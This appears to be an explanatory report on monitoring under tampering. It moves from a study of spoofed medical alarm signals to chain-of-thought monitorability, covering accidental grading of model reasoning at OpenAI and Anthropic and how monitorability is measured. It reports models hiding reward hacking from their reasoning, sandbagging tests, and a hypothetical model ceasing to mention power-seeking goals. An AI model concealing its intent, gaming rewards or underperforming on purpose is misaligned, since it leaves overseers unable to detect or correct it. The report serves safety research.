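This comparison measures the practical effect of tampering separately from how easy it is to detect. Tiny spikes in the signal and replays of an old recording were both hard to detect, but the spikes rarely changed an alarm, while the replays often silenced one.

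Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tried two alarm rules, one that used only the ECG and another that required both signals to agree. Requiring agreement reduced alarms on normal stretches from 15% to 3.7%. It also let an attacker who controlled either signal block an alarm.

| Attack | Alarms created, ECG only | Alarms created, both signals | Alarms suppressed, ECG only | Alarms suppressed, both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
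| Implausible values in the ECG | 41% | 2% | 23% | 40% |
| Old pulse recording | 0% | 1% | 0% | 38% |
| Matching old recordings of both | 6% | 1% | 32% | 48% |

The suppression figures for the combined rule are imprecise because they come from only 47 original stretches. The rules are also simplified, not those of commercial monitors, and the combined rule missed many genuine emergencies even without an attack. Still, the results show that requiring several signals to agree in order to reduce false alarms carries a risk, because an attacker may need to falsify only one of them.

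Researchers could test monitors of AI agents in a similar way, by giving an agent the same task with and without a planted instruction and comparing the alarms. They would need many runs of each version, because an agent may act differently even when its input is the same.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins also trained a classifier to distinguish attacks, sensor faults and real medical events. It scored 0.97 out of 1 for recognising attacks, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. But of 92 stretches of data from real emergencies, it labelled 71 as attacks, 19 as faults and only two correctly. It also labelled 40% of the faults as attacks. A hospital that relied on it might dismiss a real emergency as an attack. Giving the classifier more examples of emergencies helped only slightly.

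When an attacker replayed matching old recordings of both signals, all the detectors performed at or near chance. The replayed heartbeats were real and the two signals agreed, so they contained little that a detector could identify as false. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins conclude that detecting such an attack probably requires evidence from outside the signals, such as cryptographic proof of which device sent them.

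## Chain-of-thought monitoring after accidental training on the reasoning

OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents reads their chain of thought as well as their actions. The reasoning is good evidence only if training has not taught the model to make it look good. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally trained on the reasoning of some of their models, which could have this effect. This was drift rather than tampering, but it could still make warning signs disappear from the reasoning. A monitor would then raise fewer alarms even though the models behaved no better.

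### Why developers keep graders away from the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, the score for each attempt at a task often comes from a grader, another language model that reads a record of the attempt. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task by weakening the tests its code has to pass. A grader that sees only the result misses this and gives it 9 out of 10, whether or not the model's reasoning mentions the cheating. A grader that also reads the reasoning might give 2 when it mentions the cheating and 9 when it doesn't. Training can then raise the average score either by making the model cheat less or by making it write about cheating less, so that the cheating continues but the evidence of it disappears from the reasoning.

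OpenAI described this effect in March 2025. A monitor that read ungraded reasoning was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. When researchers penalised "bad thoughts" in a simplified experiment, the model learned to hide its intent and often kept cheating.

Google measured the same effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Reward hacking is cheating in which the model gets the reward without doing the task as intended. The reasoning failed to mention 11.2% of reward hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, while hacking-related words in the text became 61% less common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed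 roughly constant, which suggests the grading caused the change.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and others, warned that chain-of-thought monitoring may be fragile and asked developers to consider it when making training decisions. OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on the reasoning, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

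### The errors at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some of its graders had been able to read the reasoning of the models they were scoring. The fullest outside account is *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that received a draft of the disclosure from OpenAI. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, but it is unclear whether that is a share of all the reinforcement learning or only of one part. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a community site, also lists GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 mini as affected.

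OpenAI found the error after building a system that automatically detects when graders can see the reasoning. It ran the system on both past and new training runs. Until then, outsiders had no sign of a problem. Redwood Research had recently praised the company for apparently avoiding this kind of training, partly because the models seemed quite willing to write about their intent to misbehave.

That praise appeared in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic had reported that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning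 of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether its staff should prevent this.

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have caught the 8% error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. The chance of missing it would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000, provided the reviewer knew the reasoning should not be there. But reading 100 examples would have had less than a 1% chance of revealing the smaller error.

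An automatic check would scale better. Engineers can take a recorded episode, replace only the reasoning, and score the episode again. If the score changes by more than it does when the grader scores the same text twice, the grader is probably reading the reasoning. Unlike a test of the finished model, this check tests for the cause of the damage, and engineers can run it before training starts.

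### How OpenAI looked for damage

OpenAI first checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the scores. It compared a grader that could see the reasoning with one that couldn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions, so any effect of seeing it was too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the instructions.

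OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score over the affected part of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and again found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The score is called g-mean². *Monitoring Monitorability* defines it as the product of the true positive rate and the true negative rate:

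g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false positive rate)

The monitor looks in the chain of thought for signs of some property, such as cheating. Suppose it reads 100 cases with cheating and 100 without:

| Monitor | Cheating cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads informative reasoning | 80 | 10 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |
| Reads reasoning that often omits the cheating | 50 | 10 | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 |
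| Flags at random | 50 | 50 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 1.00 × 0.00 = 0 |

*All counts are invented.*

Because the score multiplies the two rates, a monitor can't score well by flagging everything or nothing. The score doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can be high even if most alarms in ordinary use would be false.

Monitorability also doesn't require the model to write down everything it computes. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 while multiplying long numbers. A monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the reasoning. Monitorability fails when the text leaves out information the monitor needs or presents it in a form the monitor can't interpret.

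### When noise looks like a loss of monitorability

A falling score doesn't always mean that the reasoning has become less informative. Some of OpenAI's tests compare a model's behaviour with and without an intervention, such as an instruction or hint that should make it give wrong answers on purpose. The monitor then has to recognise the intervention's influence in the reasoning. The model tries each problem 30 times in each condition, and the estimated effect is

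effect = (share of attempts with the behaviour, with the intervention) − (share without it)

OpenAI left out problems where the estimated effect was zero or negative, because the monitor has nothing to find if the intervention doesn't change the behaviour. But chance alone can produce a positive estimate. Suppose a model gets a problem wrong 40% of the time in both conditions. It might fail 14 of 30 attempts with the intervention and 10 of 30 without, for an estimated effect of 0.13. The monitor would then be scored on whether it found signs of deliberate failure in ordinary mistakes.

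Spurious problems can outnumber the real ones. Guan and colleagues simulated a set of problems in which the intervention had a large effect on 10% and none on the rest. With 1,000 problems, the old rule would keep the 100 real ones and about half of the other 900, so only about 18% of the kept problems would be real. If the monitor flagged 90% of the real problems and 10% of the spurious ones, its measured detection rate would be about 25%. That rate would fall further if the intervention stopped working on some of the 100 real problems, even if the model's reasoning was as clear as before.

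An obvious remedy is to keep a problem only if its estimated effect is large compared with its standard error, which measures how much chance typically moves the estimate:

effect > 1.96 × standard error

This removes most of the spurious problems. The ones that remain passed because chance made their effects look unusually large, so calculating the score from the same attempts would inflate it. Guan and colleagues therefore split the attempts at random. They use 18 from each condition to decide whether to keep the problem and the other 12 to calculate the score, again requiring a positive effect.

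Suppose the model from the earlier example fails 11 of the 18 attempts with the intervention and 5 of the 18 without. The effect is 0.33 and the standard error about 0.16, so the problem narrowly passes. The other 12 attempts in each condition were not used to get that lucky result, so their average effect is still zero. About half the time they will show no positive effect, and the problem will be dropped. By this arithmetic, only about 1% of problems without a real effect pass both steps, so about 11 spurious problems would remain in the simulated set instead of 450.

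The filter changed the interpretation of one of OpenAI's results. In a test of sandbagging (performing badly on purpose), the score had appeared to fall late in a large training run, while the average effect of the intervention fell towards zero. The researchers read samples from before and after the drop and found that many of the later wrong answers didn't match the one the hint suggested, so the model was probably just making mistakes. With the new filter, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onward. OpenAI doesn't report a score when the share is below 10%, so the apparent drop disappeared.

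The missing score means only that the test could no longer measure monitorability, which may still have declined. The filter also removes some real effects. With 18 attempts per condition, an intervention that raised the failure rate from 40% to 60% would pass the filter only about a quarter of the time.

### What a stable score could miss

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that the error probably did little harm. Its reviewer estimates that the investigation removed 80% of the extra concern the error had raised about deploying the models. The tests rule out a large effect on the graders, which had been plausible beforehand, and the reviewer found no major problem with how OpenAI calculates the monitorability score.

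The remaining concern is that the comparison of graders, like the comparison of quantized files, can't detect effects below a certain size. If rewording a grader's instructions changes 3% of its verdicts, which the reviewer considers plausible, the test can't rule out that access to the reasoning changed another 1%. Redwood Research would have preferred OpenAI to report how much access changed the average reward, relative to how much rewards normally vary.

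To show how a small effect could matter, the reviewer imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking occasionally wrote that it wanted power for itself:

1. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories.
2. In 0.1% of those, the reasoning mentioned such a goal, and the grader lowered the score because of it.
3. The share of all trajectories in which this happened was 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 in a million.
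4. Over the course of training, the model learned to stop mentioning the goal, and the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.

Redwood Research gives the product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the correct value is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The published figure would be right if 1% of the graded trajectories mentioned the goal.

The monitorability score would barely change in this scenario, because it measures whether the reasoning reveals other things, such as the influence of a hint. Comparing graders on an ordinary sample would also probably miss a difference that affects 1 in 1,000 verdicts.

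Whether 15 trajectories in a million could teach a model anything depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The reviewer guesses that the run might have used ten trillion tokens, which would make 0.0015% of it 150 million tokens. Redwood Research argues that even a tiny fraction of the run could exceed the total training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability deteriorates. But it used the fraction that is ten times too large, so its argument is weaker than it appears, and outsiders can't check whether it still holds.

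OpenAI has more direct evidence against the worry. It ran several experiments in which it deliberately used graders to put pressure on some property of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. The amounts of training tested did not change those properties. In all but one experiment, the pressure affected more samples than the accidental training did in any released model. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested. But training may change different properties at different speeds, and a rare admission of a bad goal might disappear faster than a confident tone. The reviewer would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties like these rare admissions.

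OpenAI's staff told Redwood Research that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share why. They may have read enough of the trajectories to rule it out. If 0.1% of the trajectories mentioned a desire for power, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did. This would help only if the sample came from early in training, before the model had learned to stop mentioning it.

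The reviewer estimates a chance of about 3% that the error suppressed mentions of power-seeking or other worrying things. Even if it did, the reasoning would probably reveal a harmful action when the model attempted one. Developers would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals. Without it, they might trust the model too much, or use its outputs to train later models that inherit the problem.

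Both estimates are one reviewer's judgement and depend on how far to trust OpenAI. Readers will find the case very reasonable if they assume that the undisclosed details support the company. But according to Redwood Research, the public material leaves out too much to convince anyone at all who suspects OpenAI of selecting favourable evidence. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication.

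### Innocent reasons for terse or odd reasoning

Reasoning can also become less informative when no grader reads it. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* reports that penalising certain content in a model's final outputs also made that content rarer in its reasoning, although the model's behaviour did not change. Redwood Research suspects that this spillover affects Anthropic's models more than the accidental grading did, because the models sometimes reason in the part of the answer that graders are supposed to read.

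Even a routine training setting can affect whether a model's reasoning matches its actions. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) trained models that learned to exploit flaws in a programming task despite instructions not to. The reasoning did not match the model's actions in a run that used a KL penalty, a common technique that keeps a model's word choices close to those it started with, but it did match in a run without the penalty. Two runs are too few to establish how often this happens, but developers could easily choose such a setting without thinking about monitoring.

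Developers may also want shorter reasoning because it costs less and arrives faster. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a warning that rewarding shorter, more readable or more uniform reasoning could stop the reasoning from reflecting how the model reached its answer. Developers can't tell from length alone whether a model has dropped polite connecting phrases, which may leave it as easy to monitor as before, or the reason for an action, which makes it harder to monitor.

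More capable models may need to write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what the reasoning looks like. Models that predicted text better before further training, or that had certain changes in architecture, could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over how the reasoning looks. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence linking better text prediction to unwritten reasoning.

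GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, scored lower on monitorability than earlier models, and the cause is unclear. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's system card, OpenAI's staff attribute the drop to a jump in capability, not to graders reading the reasoning or to a new architecture. The commentary argues that the drop was larger than the earlier trend would predict, so something else may have contributed. Outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to settle this. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that its tests of unreleased models point to a wider trend, in which several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

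Odd wording is equally ambiguous. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* notes that GPT-5 sometimes produced gibberish in its reasoning, although most models' reasoning is still understandable. It also found that many developers of open-weight models don't disclose how much pressure their training puts on the reasoning. A monitor's operators therefore may not know whether strange text is normal for a model or a sign of a fault.

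Developers may be able to repair reasoning that has deteriorated. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It needs no examples of bad behaviour and no monitor, so the model isn't rewarded for satisfying a particular one. They tried it on models that had become harder to monitor for three known reasons: compressed reasoning, training against a monitor, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three cases.

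This still rewards the reasoning itself, which developers have generally tried to avoid. Its designers argue that the type of reward matters, since penalizing a model for mentioning cheating encourages silence, while rewarding informative text should encourage disclosure. But the experiments used models with problems the researchers knew about. A developer who doesn't know what a model has stopped mentioning would find it harder to confirm that the repair worked.

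### Measuring hidden information by its use to a reader

Gibberish to one reader may be a clear note to another. Decision theory offers a way to measure the difference, because it values information by how much it improves someone's decisions. To apply this to a chain of thought, a researcher can give two readers the same task, such as predicting what the model will do next, and record how often each succeeds with and without the text. One reader might be a copy of the model that wrote it, and the other the monitor. The hidden information is then the difference between their gains:

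gap = (copy's success with the text − without it) − (monitor's success with the text − without it)

| Reasoning text | Copy's success, without → with | Monitor's success, without → with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% → 90% | 50% → 88% | 2 points |
| Terse or odd | 50% → 90% | 50% → 60% | 30 points |
| Leaves out the relevant facts | 50% → 52% | 50% → 52% | 0 points |

*All figures are invented.*

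This measure doesn't require anyone to decide whether a text looks suspicious, or to know in advance how information might be hidden in it. But the result depends on the task and the readers. A monitor that knows little chemistry would gain less from a chemist's honest notes than another chemist would, so a large gap may only mean the monitor needs more knowledge. A baseline from ordinary work on the same kind of task would show how large the gap normally is.

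A large gap also doesn't show intent, since a model that learned to abbreviate because its developers rewarded brevity could produce the same 30-point gap as one that was concealing something. The gap in the last row is zero because neither reader learns anything useful, so the measure would miss the omission that Redwood Research worries about.
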